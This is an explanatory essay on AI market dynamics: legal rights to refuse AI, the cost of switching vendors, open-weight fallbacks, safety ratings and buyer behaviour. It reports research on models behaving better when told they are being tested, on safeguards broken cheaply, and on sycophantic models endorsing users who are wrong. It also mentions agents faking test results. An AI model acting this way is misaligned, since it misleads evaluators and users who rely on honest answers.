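Very few workers anywhere have a legal right to refuse AI. In the United States, most employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, and refusing to use the company's software is not legally protected. An employee might win an exception because of a disability or a sincere religious objection, but only by making an individual case. Californians can opt out of certain automated decisions about them, but this right doesn't cover an employee who is told to write reports with AI.

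Unions have sometimes won protections against compulsory AI use that legislators haven't provided. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT, though writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. The clause works because it binds every major studio, so none can gain by insisting on AI. A single writer demanding the same term would be easier to replace.

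German works councils, which employees elect, have a narrower power that could matter a good deal for quotas. A firm needs their consent before it introduces technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. An employer that wanted to log each person's queries, as the Chinese firm did, would almost certainly need that consent. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court found that a council had no such right where staff were allowed to use ChatGPT through their own accounts, since the employer couldn't see what they did there. So the councils' power covers the tracking of AI use more clearly than the use of AI itself.

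People affected by others' use of AI have stronger protection, at least in Europe. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that allow such decisions, but a company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court read the article broadly, ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily, even if the lender formally has the last word. In 2025 Britain allowed more decisions without human involvement, but kept the right to ask for a human afterwards.

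Consumer law is also starting to include a right to talk to a person. EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, due to apply from June 2026, let customers ask for a human when a firm explains a contract through a chatbot. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying only on automated customer service. Both rules address the complaint that people can't get a machine to understand their problem, which has little to do with safety.

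How much these rights to human review help depends on who does the reviewing and how. A bank can comply with two reviewers and a long queue, and most customers will give up. These laws also don't prevent the reviewer from reading an AI's summary of the case first, perhaps because her employer tracks how often she does.

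## How hard is it to change from one AI system to another?

Opening an account with a second AI vendor takes a few minutes. Replacing a system takes much longer if it already stores a person's details or runs part of a firm's work. Most of the effort goes into making the new system work as well as the old one. Firms rarely drop one vendor for another, but the most popular vendor keeps changing.

### What a person can take along

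Someone who switches chatbots after a year of daily use leaves behind her old conversations and the assistant's stored notes about her. The conversations are easier to take with her than the notes. ChatGPT, for example, lets users download their whole history as a file. She can search the file, but a new assistant can't use its contents unless she supplies the relevant parts. She also has to rebuild any custom settings and upload her documents again.

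The notes, which vendors usually call memory, record details like her diet, her job and her preference for short answers. She can ask the old assistant to list them and paste the list into the new one. That takes minutes, but the list may leave out preferences that the assistant picked up from earlier conversations but didn't record. The wildlife photographer who expected to spend a whole day teaching Claude about his interest in birds could probably save time this way, though he would still have to correct the new assistant's mistakes.

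When someone switches AI systems, some of her habits carry over, such as giving plenty of background, but her sense of where the assistant goes wrong does not. If she has learned that her old chatbot invents book titles, she knows to check them, but she doesn't yet know what to check in the new one. A safer system could therefore cause her more trouble than the old one for the first few weeks.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, argue that people should be able to take their "personal context" from one assistant to another, and that regulators could require vendors to allow it. Otherwise, they warn, AI will lock people in, as social networks lock in users who have spent years building a following. This comparison overstates how hard it is to leave an AI system, because a user can take an assistant's notes about her diet to a new assistant but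 cannot take her followers to a new social network. A portability rule should therefore achieve more for chatbots than for social networks.

### What a firm can take along

A firm has much more to move, and even the parts that it can copy as files usually need testing again.

| What the firm has | What carries over | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Rewording and testing for the new model |
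| Tuned models | The training examples | The tuning |
| Connected tools | Connectors built to a shared standard | Other connectors, permissions and tests |
| Security approval | The firm's own checklist | The review of the new vendor |
| Staff training | General skills | Knowledge of the particular product |
| Contracts | Little | Price, data and liability terms |

Prompts are the instructions, written in ordinary language, that a firm sends to the model with each request. Models respond differently to the same wording, so a prompt that works well with one may work badly with another. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by a16z, found that this had become a bigger problem within a year. In 2024 most of the firms surveyed had designed their applications to make swapping models easy. By 2025 many were building agents,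 and one executive said that the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, that its agents' instructions ran to many pages, and that changing models could take "a lot of engineering time".

Agents are harder to move to a new model than chatbots are, because an agent's mistakes add up over many steps. Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, it completes about 90% of claims without an error. If a new model gets each step right only 97% of the time until someone rewrites the prompts, that figure falls to about 74%. A chatbot that answers single questions would drop only from 99% to 97%, which few customers would notice. The new model may be better and safer once the firm has adapted its prompts, but the firm has to pay for that work first.

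Tuning means training a model further on a firm's own examples. A firm that switches vendors can reuse the examples, but it generally can't take a tuned version of a vendor's private model with it. Wang and colleagues report that firms were tuning models less because newer ones do almost as well with the examples in a long prompt. Prompts are also easier to move than tuned models, so this obstacle to switching was shrinking, though agents were creating another.

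Vendors can make switching more expensive by selling a model together with tools for building and running applications. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, an analysis of AI supply chains, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that an application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another model. They reason from how the industry works and don't measure how often this happens.

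Approval is slow because, as *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* notes, a firm has to review each vendor's security, compare documents that follow no common format, and negotiate how long the vendor may keep the firm's data and whether it may train on that data. Contracts can add further delay. When the Pentagon decided in February 2026 to stop using Claude, it allowed six months for the change.

Firms can decide how much of the work of switching to do in advance. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can connect to different vendors' models, because it did not want to depend on one. Morgan Stanley chose a close partnership with OpenAI instead. JPMorgan's approach costs more at the start, but if one model proves unsafe, its staff can keep working in the same portal while its engineers change the model. Morgan Stanley may get more out of OpenAI's products but find it harder to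 leave.

### What users do when switching is easy

Software developers can avoid much of the technical work of switching by using OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one account and one standard format. Changing models there can be as simple as changing a name in the code, though the developer still has to adapt the prompts. OpenRouter therefore offers a way to see what users do when one part of the work of switching nearly disappears.

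Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected OpenRouter's daily usage figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025. He compared usage before and after the release of three new models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If users were leaving an older model for a new one, the older model's usage should have fallen as the new one's rose. This reasoning assumes that nothing else changed demand at the same time, and that the release did not draw people to or away from OpenRouter.

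Fradkin reported three findings:

- Developers adopted better models quickly. Usage jumped on release and settled within a few weeks.
- New models differed in where their users came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had no obvious effect on rivals. The two Gemini models grew without a visible fall in anyone else's usage, which suggests that people were using them for new work.
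- Popular applications used several models at once. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second.

The last finding is weaker evidence of switching than it seems, because it describes applications rather than people. If half of a coding tool's users always chose Claude and the other half Gemini, the tool would appear to use both, even though no user had ever switched.

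Fradkin was puzzled that demand lasted when switching looked easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a coding test, with 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning mode. Claude was still used more. Part of the reason may be that OpenRouter at first offered only a limited free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude may also have been better at things the test missed, or the coding tools may have worked more smoothly with it. Usage figures alone don't show how many customers prefer the product and how many stay because switching is a nuisance.

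Fradkin and three co-authors later followed OpenRouter through all of 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on records of firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four work for Microsoft and Fradkin also works for Amazon; both companies sell access to AI models. The paper describes a market that changes very fast. The ten models that developers used most in December 2025 made up about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, and none of them had been on sale in February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

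In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50% in two years, but most of these firms sent over 90% of their usage to just one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly experimenting. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models often got both from the same vendor.

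The same caution applies to a16z's finding that 81% of very large companies use three or more families of models, since that figure includes companies that were only testing some of them. Still, a company that sends just 5% of its work to a second vendor has done some useful preparation, because it has probably approved that vendor and has a few people who know how its system behaves.

Buyers may also have fewer alternatives for a particular task than they do across the whole market. A firm that wants a safer coding model, for example, can't count the best translation model as an alternative. Demirer and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for different kinds of work on OpenRouter. For programming, health and marketing, among others, it was between 3,000 and 5,000, about the level of a market split equally between two or three firms. It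 was much lower for all uses together.

### Few firms leave, but market shares swing

The usual evidence that firms stay with their vendors is a survey by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, of 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. In the year before the survey, which ran in June and July 2025, 11% had changed vendor, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had not changed models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes the respondents as "enterprise teams", but the sample also included start-ups. Eleven per cent of 150 is 16 or 17 respondents, so even if the sample was random, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 16%.

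In the same report, Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, and that Anthropic had taken the lead with 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. It benefits if people believe that customers are choosing Anthropic and tend to stay with the vendor they choose.

Investors' estimates of market share differ in ways that match their interests. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Menlo put OpenAI's share of large firms' spending on language models at 27% in 2025 and Anthropic's at 40%. But a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI received about 56% of very large companies' spending. The firms used different samples and definitions, which could explain the gap without any distortion. The exact shares are unreliable, but both investors report that Anthropic and Google were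 gaining on OpenAI. That finding is more convincing because a16z had no reason to want it.

A vendor can lose about a third of its market share without losing any customers, because the market is growing so fast. Menlo estimated that spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Suppose a vendor starts with half of the $3.5 billion, or $1.75 billion, keeps all of it, and wins a fifth of the extra $4.9 billion. Its sales grow by more than half, to $2.73 billion, but its share falls from 50% to about 33%.

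Existing customers can also shift their spending without counting as switchers. A bank that keeps its OpenAI chatbot and gives its programmers Claude would probably say in a survey that it hasn't changed vendor, even if the programmers soon account for most of its bill. A few very large customers can also shift market share. The change in market share that Menlo reported built up over a year and a half, while its switching question covered only one year.

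The low switching rate doesn't show how many customers are locked in, since some of the 89% surely stayed because they were satisfied or because their vendor's next model was good enough. Menlo describes changing vendors as relatively easy. To find out how many customers are stuck, a survey would have to ask whether they wanted to leave and couldn't, as KLAS Research did with hospitals. Lock-in matters partly because it reduces vendors' safety work in Burnat and Davidson's model.

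Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), gives a hint about why some firms change systems. Organisations adopting a new model most often mentioned security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). "Security and safety" covers both protecting company data and how the model behaves, so we can't tell from this figure how many firms cared about harm to other people. By 2025 Menlo was reporting that performance drove most decisions.

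Customers change versions much more readily than vendors. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release in May 2025, 45% of Anthropic's customers were using Claude 4 Sonnet, while use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. A vendor can therefore reach many of its customers quickly with a new model, whether it is safer or less safe than the last. But a16z found that OpenAI's customers commonly keep older models because they still work well enough. Those customers miss later safety improvements unless the vendor also updates the old model.

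### Open-weight models as a fallback

A firm that loses confidence in its vendor can switch to an open-weight model, which no vendor can withdraw once people have downloaded it. This fallback is more useful if the model isn't far behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

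Other measures give similar or longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of about four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on material that resembles the public tests, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a firm would notice in its own work. Even then, the fallback would be about as capable as a system many firms were happily paying for less than a year earlier. None of these measures covers safety, so a model three months behind in capability may be further behind in resisting misuse, or not behind at all.

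A firm without its own powerful computers can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Demirer and colleagues found that at least ten companies offered each of 14 such models, at prices about 90% below those of private models with similar test scores. Customers can therefore change hosts and keep the same model.

Hosts don't all provide the same service, however. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that sends requests to different hosts. They work for the company that runs it and would gain from customers spreading their requests across hosts. From October to December 2025, hosts offering the same named model differed in speed, how much text the model could take in and how they handled errors, though their prices were often close. Choosing among hosts cut the cost of one model by 37.8% in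 a simulated comparison with its official supplier, and raised the average speed of another by about 90%.

Li and colleagues did not test whether answers from different hosts were equally good. Hosts may run a compressed copy of a model to save money, or add safety filters of their own. A hospital that has tested an open-weight model at one host would therefore need to test it again at the next, even though the model has the same name. Li and colleagues also found that older versions stayed in use after newer ones came out. They suggest that customers keep a version once they have tuned their prompts to it and tested it, which is plausible, but their data don't establish the reason.

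Most firms haven't prepared an open-weight model as a fallback. In Menlo's survey, open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI work in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. One respondent started with Llama and DeepSeek but moved everything to private models because the open ones didn't perform as well. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. A firm that first tries an open-weight model in the week its vendor fails would have to rewrite prompts, reconnect tools and approve a host all at once.

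### Making it easier to leave

Shared technical standards can reduce the work of reconnecting tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to use other software, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it over to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. A company can write one connector for its calendar or database, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. Connecting 20 tools to three assistants could take 60 connectors without a shared standard, but takes only 20 with the protocol, plus support for it in each assistant.

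The firm still has to set permissions again and check that the new model picks the right tool at the right moment. The protocol probably makes it cheaper to add a second vendor, but so much else changed in 2025 that its effect on switching is hard to isolate. Menlo lists the protocol, an open standard that Anthropic invented, among the reasons for Anthropic's growth.

Standards also work less well in practice than on paper. Many hosts accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so that customers don't have to rewrite their software. Li and colleagues note that a host can claim to support a format and still reject some settings, return blank error messages or change the layout of its replies. Any of these faults could break an application that worked with another host.

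Developers can pay an intermediary to deal with the different vendors. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy, so a firm spending $10,000 a month pays about $550 for easy access to other models. Usage on OpenRouter moves quickly between vendors, but its customers are mostly app developers and young companies, who may like to experiment anyway. An older company, such as an established insurer, might pay the same fee and never change models.

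Vendors have started to build tools that help individuals move an old assistant's memory to a new one. Anthropic added one to Claude in October 2025. The user pastes a prompt supplied by the tool into her old assistant, which lists what it has stored, and she copies the list into Claude. The tool therefore depends on the old assistant giving a full answer. Anthropic promoted an improved version in March 2026, when many people were already leaving ChatGPT for other reasons, so the growth in Claude's users that spring is poor evidence that the tool caused anyone to switch.

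European law supports part of this. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can ask a company for the personal data they have provided, in a format other software can read. Regulators' guidance extends this to data the company observed, such as a record of what someone did, but not to conclusions it drew from that data. The photographer could therefore demand his conversations about birds, but perhaps not a note of Gemini's inference about how much he cares about birds. If he gave a new assistant all the conversations, it could probably draw the same conclusion.

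The EU's Data Act goes further for customers of cloud services. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Suppliers may charge only what the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all. The rules cover software that customers use over the internet, so they very probably cover many hosted AI systems, although legislators wrote them mainly for cloud computing.

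The Data Act mostly deals with costs that the supplier controls. Suppose changing AI vendors costs a firm 40 units: 5 for exit fees and delays, 10 for exporting data and reconnecting tools, and 25 for rewriting and testing prompts and retraining staff. A law that removed the exit costs and halved the export work would cut the total to 30. That would help, but the firm would still have to do the largest part of the work, on prompts and retraining, itself. The ban on charges hasn't begun, so it is too early to measure its effect on how many firms switch.

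A company can also make switching harder by shutting rival assistants out of a product that people already use. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses on WhatsApp that barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from January 2026, but kept its own assistant there. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the terms in Italy. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month, and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to impose temporary measures while the case continued. Meta responded in March by offering to let rivals back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee.

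Access of this kind mainly helps people use more than one assistant at a time (multi-homing). A WhatsApp user who can message two assistants in the same app can compare their answers without moving anything. But if the rival has to pay a fee that Meta's own assistant does not, it may decide that free users on WhatsApp aren't worth the cost, leaving the user with one assistant.

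## Do buyers choose safer systems when they can?

Being able to switch systems does little for safety if buyers can't tell which one is safer, or if they can tell but prefer the less safe one. Both happen with AI. Most users have no practical way to compare the safety of two chatbots, and in experiments people were more eager to return to a chatbot that flattered them than to one that told them they were wrong.

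### Why safety is hard to see

The economist George Akerlof explained in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) how a market can go wrong when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). A buyer who can't tell a good car from a lemon offers a price between what the two are worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers lower their offers further.

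Suppose a safe AI system is worth 100 a year to a firm and costs its vendor 85 to supply, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. If half the systems on sale are safe and the firm can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, 80. Vendors of safe systems then lose at least 5 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Buyers work out that only careless systems remain and pay no more than 60. Nobody sells the safe system, even though it would have created more value (15 above its cost, against 10).

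Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licences could help. A guarantee is a believable sign of quality because it costs the seller of a bad car more than the seller of a good one. Guarantees work less well for AI safety, because somebody has to notice the failure and trace it to the system.

Someone who buys a defective car usually finds out within months. But buyers can't judge some qualities even after using a product or service, such as whether a car repair was necessary. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence" qualities in 1973, and AI safety is partly one of them. Suppose system A gives a dangerously wrong answer once in 10,000 questions and system B once in 2,000. Someone who asks 1,000 questions a year has about a 10% chance of getting such an answer from A and a 39% chance from B. So about 61% of such users of B would get no dangerous answer that year,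 although B gives such answers five times as often as A, and some of the others wouldn't recognise the one they got.

A large firm can do better by checking a sample. In 20,000 answers from each system, it would expect to find about two dangerous ones from A and ten from B. But at a minute per answer, checking each system would take one person about two months.

### What buyers can consult

Leading developers publish a document, usually called a system card or model card, with each major model to describe how they tested it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. These documents can be very informative, but some run to well over a hundred pages, and each developer picks its own tests, so buyers can rarely compare two documents line by line. A developer that searches harder for faults will have more to report, so its model may look worse than one that nobody examined closely.

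AI systems may also behave better during a test than in normal use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in 32 scenarios with varying odds of success, public support, deaths and cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", and ten times without it. The sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models, by an average of 13.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Models are seldom told so plainly that they are being tested, though they may guess. If every model improved equally when tested, a buyer could still trust the ranking, but not the scores. The ranking could be wrong too if some models improved more than others.

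Outside evaluators at least apply the same test to every vendor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a separate tracker, launched in December, found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. This weakens the case for relying on an open-weight model as a fallback if a vendor becomes careless.

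The best-known rating covers companies rather than models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff at the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each of nine companies in each domain, choosing for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved, and the institute averaged the grades. Two of the domains are current harms and "existential safety", which deals with preventing catastrophe from much more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades:

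| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The overall grade can mislead a buyer with a specific concern. Meta ranks above Alibaba overall but well below it on current harms, which probably matter more to a hospital choosing software for its wards. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, and only nine concern current harms. Sharing information deserves credit, but a company that shares little may still sell a reliable product.

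eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in real use. Another difficulty is that the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether they agreed about a company or split between B and F. The institute also has a cause to promote. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, and low grades for the whole industry help that campaign. This is a reason to read the grades critically, though the institute did not award them itself, and it is hard to see how the campaign would gain from putting one company above another.

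Company ratings also go out of date quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. A firm that signed a two-year contract because of such a promise would have lost some of the assurance it signed for.

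Few people seem to choose a chatbot by its safety rating. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults in early March 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Gemini, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. Three months earlier, the index had given Claude's maker, Anthropic, a C+ and Grok's maker, xAI, a D. Price, fame and bundling may explain this better than indifference to safety. Grok comes with the social network X, and Gemini with many Android phones.

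### Do people prefer the chatbot that serves them worse?

A chatbot that tells people they are right when they are wrong does harm that its users are unlikely to notice. Researchers call this excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people respond to it. An extended version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

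The researchers first measured how common flattery is in 11 widely used models. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across a broader set of requests for advice, the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did.

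In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants then answered questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much flattery changed the average score in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chats.

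| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People slightly preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chats, the 13% difference was about 0.6 of a point on the seven-point scale. Like Akerlof's buyers, who can't tell which cars are lemons, participants had trouble telling when they were being flattered. They called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't.

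The evidence that the preferred chatbot served people worse is clearer for the imagined disputes, where a crowd of readers had judged the person to be at fault. Nobody had made that judgment about the conflicts in the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were surely in the right. The critical chatbot's instructions required it to tell them otherwise, so they had a good reason to prefer the other one.

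Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may reflect dislike of a scolding chatbot more than a taste for flattery. Each person used only one version for a few minutes and predicted what they would do later, without having to choose between two products or pay for either. The experiments are good evidence that flattery raises the ratings companies collect from users, but weaker evidence about which subscription people would buy.

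Developers use these ratings in training. If users score flattering replies 9% higher and a developer trains its next model to earn higher scores, the model will tend to flatter more, even if nobody at the company wants that. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem, and they want regulators to consider audits before release.

### The protests over GPT-4o

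OpenAI's customers have pushed the company both toward and away from flattery. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised people so lavishly that users mocked it in public. OpenAI reversed the update within days.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some missed a companion they had talked to every day, and others said the new model was colder or had disrupted the way they worked. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

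OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. People who thought of the model as a partner were upset that it would be removed the day before Valentine's Day, but this time the protests failed.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share was higher among people who had the choice, because only paying subscribers could still pick the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people.

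Both episodes make sense if people dislike obvious flattery but enjoy flattery that feels sincere. In April the praise was absurd, so users complained. In August many admirers of the same model described it as warm and understanding. Not all of them were knowingly choosing a less safe system, and some probably wanted only the writing style. But GPT-4o's reputation for flattery had been in the news for months, so ignorance can't fully explain their choice.

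### The move to Claude in early 2026

Many people changed chatbots on principle in late February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% on the 28th. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on the 28th compared with the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

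These percentages don't show how many people left. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, and ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose 3% on the Monday after the deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* notes that the figure of more than 700,000 pledges to cancel comes from the organisers of the boycott campaign QuitGPT. The campaign also began in early February, weeks before the Pentagon deal.

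Claude seems to have kept its new users, at least for the first few months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily users of American chatbot apps rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. Surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that 3.0% of American adults had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The first survey ran from 3 to 5 March, after the surge had begun, so the series has no earlier figure for comparison. But TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites fell from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April. None of these sources followed the same people over time, so Claude may have lost some of the users who joined in March and replaced them with others.

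YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* did follow individuals, but not the March arrivals. It tracked 2,439 Americans who were already paying for both services in December 2025. By the end of June, about a quarter of them paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. Among people who had paid only for ChatGPT, 80% were still subscribers. The people who paid for both had tried the two products for a while, so their choice probably reflects their opinion of the products as much as any principle.

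ChatGPT as a whole barely suffered. Its share of American daily app users fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, but it had already fallen every month since December, as Apptopia reported. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, put its audience at over a billion monthly users in June. In September it reached a record 61 billion sessions, 81% of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). (The shares differ so much because one counts people who open an app on a given day in one country, and the other counts every visit.)

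*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that the market may reward Anthropic's mission. The surge shows that a company's stand on principle can win customers quickly, but it does not show whether people want safer systems. The Claude that people downloaded on 28 February was no safer than the one they could have downloaded a week earlier. They were reacting to how two companies had behaved over military use, and some had other grievances. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, people on social media also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump.

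Factors other than the dispute helped Claude too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that the app ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February and had stayed in the top ten since. Comscore (2026), which measures online audiences, credits Claude's growth to its features and performance as well as its reputation.

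People who choose an AI system by its maker's conduct also lack some of the information they need. In July the experts behind the safety index, who had ranked Anthropic first, criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan (2026) writes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Someone who had switched to Claude in March to avoid any connection to the war could not have known either.

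### What firms mean by safety

Firms that buy AI have more money at stake than individuals and more staff to check it, but their answers about what matters to them are hard to interpret. Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, for example, ranked "security and safety" just ahead of price by counting how many organisations mentioned each reason, so it doesn't show how much weight they gave it. A firm that would pay 1% more for a safer model counts the same as one that would pay double.

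The routine checks that firms make before buying software suggest that most of them take safety to mean data security. American buyers commonly ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the vendor's controls in up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor could pass while selling a model that flatters its users or hides its mistakes. A newer international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems but does not certify that any particular model behaves well.

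Firms have reason to focus on data security when they choose a vendor. If the vendor leaks customer records, the firm faces fines and angry customers, but if the vendor's chatbot helps a fraudster, the victims are usually someone else's customers. Agents may change this, because a firm whose agent deletes files or fakes a test result to finish a job suffers the damage itself. Alignment could then become an ordinary quality concern, even for buyers who never thought of it as safety.

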